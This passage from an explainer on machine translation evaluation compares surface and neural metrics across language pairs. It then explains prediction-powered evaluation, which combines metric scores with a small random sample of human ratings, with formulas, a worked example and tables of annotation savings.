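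Results for single language pairs show why surface metrics are still worth reporting. Against the strong systems, chrF had an accuracy of 0.02 for English–Czech, compared with 0.996 for COMET, but 0.79 for Japanese–Chinese, compared with 0.22 for COMET. Across all the systems compared with Tower, chrF was more accurate than every neural metric in four of the 11 pairs (English–Icelandic, English–Japanese, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese). Without human ratings, nobody could have identified these four pairs. A fall in chrF is therefore a reason to have people examine the translations, but not to reject the system.

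The best set in the table combines both families of metrics, which supports reporting them together. But the sets that contain neural metrics differ only slightly, and these differences all come from comparisons with a single system.

A team could also use past human ratings to learn how much weight to give each metric. In *Dynamic Meta-Metrics*, Zhang, Vasselli and colleagues (2026) did this with WMT data from 2021 to 2024 and tested the combinations on four language pairs from 2025. A small neural network that combined the metrics reached an average soft pairwise accuracy of 0.787, slightly above the 0.768 of GEMBA, its best single input at system level. Simple linear weights scored only 0.373, so weights that fit past competitions can fail on new systems. Zhang and colleagues also warn that such a combination can learn the quirks of its component metrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge,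 scored 0.851, higher than any of the combinations.

### Combining metric scores with a small human sample

When the metrics disagree, or when all of them may be biased, human ratings are the best way to settle the question. A team may be able to afford ratings for only 100 of its 1,000 test passages. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use metric scores to get more information from such a sample. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, estimates the difference in human scores between two systems. Their formula can be rearranged as:

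estimate = H + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated)

H is the new system's average lead in human score on the rated passages. M_rated and M_unrated are its average leads in metric score on the rated and unrated passages, and λ sets how much the metric affects the estimate. If the metric shows a larger lead on the rated passages than on the unrated ones, the rated sample probably favours the new system by chance, so the formula lowers the estimate.

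Suppose people score the new system 2.0 points higher on the 100 rated passages. The metric shows a lead of 1.5 points on those passages and 1.0 on the other 900, and λ is 2. The estimate is 2.0 + 2 × (1.0 − 1.5) = 1.0 point. If the metric scores the new system 3 points too high on every passage, its leads become 4.5 and 4.0, but their difference is still −0.5, so the estimate remains 1.0. The metric's average lead over all 1,000 passages, however, rises from about 1 point to about 4.

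The value of λ that gives the most precise estimate is:

λ = Cov(D_H, D_M) / ((1 + L/U) × Var(D_M))

D_H and D_M are the differences between the two systems in human and metric score on a single passage, L is the number of rated passages and U the number of unrated ones. With this λ, the share of human ratings saved is:

saving = U / (L + U) × ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between D_H and D_M. If ρ is 0.4 in the example, the variance falls by 0.9 × 0.16, or 14.4%. The 100 ratings are then as informative as 117 would be without the metric.

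The savings are modest because they depend on the square of the correlation. The table gives the average saving over all pairs of systems in four WMT datasets, assuming many more passages are unrated than rated.

| Metric | English–German, 2022 | English–Russian, 2022 | Chinese–English, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| chrF | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
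| BLEURT-20 | 10.2% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 14.0% |
| COMET | 14.0% | 10.2% | 9.3% | 14.9% |
| MetricX | 15.5% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 6.1% |

If an English–German comparison needed 400 human-rated passages without a metric, it would need about 338 with MetricX and about 395 with BLEU. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the metric follows human ratings from one passage to the next. Surface metrics such as BLEU are a poor choice here because independence from other metrics brings no benefit when the human sample already corrects for bias.

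More importantly, combining a metric with human ratings protects against a misleading metric. Gao and colleagues tested this on passages that people had already rated, hiding most of the ratings and trying to recover the result given by all of them. The 95% intervals calculated from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they combined GEMBA's scores with 20 to 200 human-rated passages, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the human ratings alone.

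With very small samples, the standard test can find improvements that aren't there too often. In simulations with 20 rated passages and two equally good systems, it wrongly found the new system better in up to 12.3% of trials, when the rate should have been 5%. A version based on random sign changes, similar to approximate randomization, stayed close to 5%. It also helps if raters score both systems on the same passages. Using different passages for each system roughly doubled the variance of the prediction-powered estimate for English–German.

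#### When the system was tuned to the metric

The central guarantee still holds for a tuned system. Gao and colleagues prove that for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, or right on average over random samples, even if the metric is inaccurate. Tuning may badly inflate a system's metric scores, but if the team chooses the rated passages at random, the inflation is on average the same in the rated and unrated groups and cancels out.

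That random choice is essential. The estimate can be wrong if the team rates only passages where the metric shows a large gain, or if it rates passages it used to develop the system. The estimate will also tend to be too high if the team tests many variants and reports only the best. In practice, teams calculate λ from the rated passages, so the guarantee is only approximate and holds better with larger samples.

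These savings may not hold for tuned systems. Gao and colleagues did not report results for tuned systems separately, but the passage-level distortions that Pombal and colleagues found suggest that tuning can weaken the correlation between metric differences and human differences. If that correlation fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the saving would fall from 16% to 4%, even with unlimited unrated passages. The team would still get a fair comparison but would need to pay for nearly as many human ratings as without the metric.
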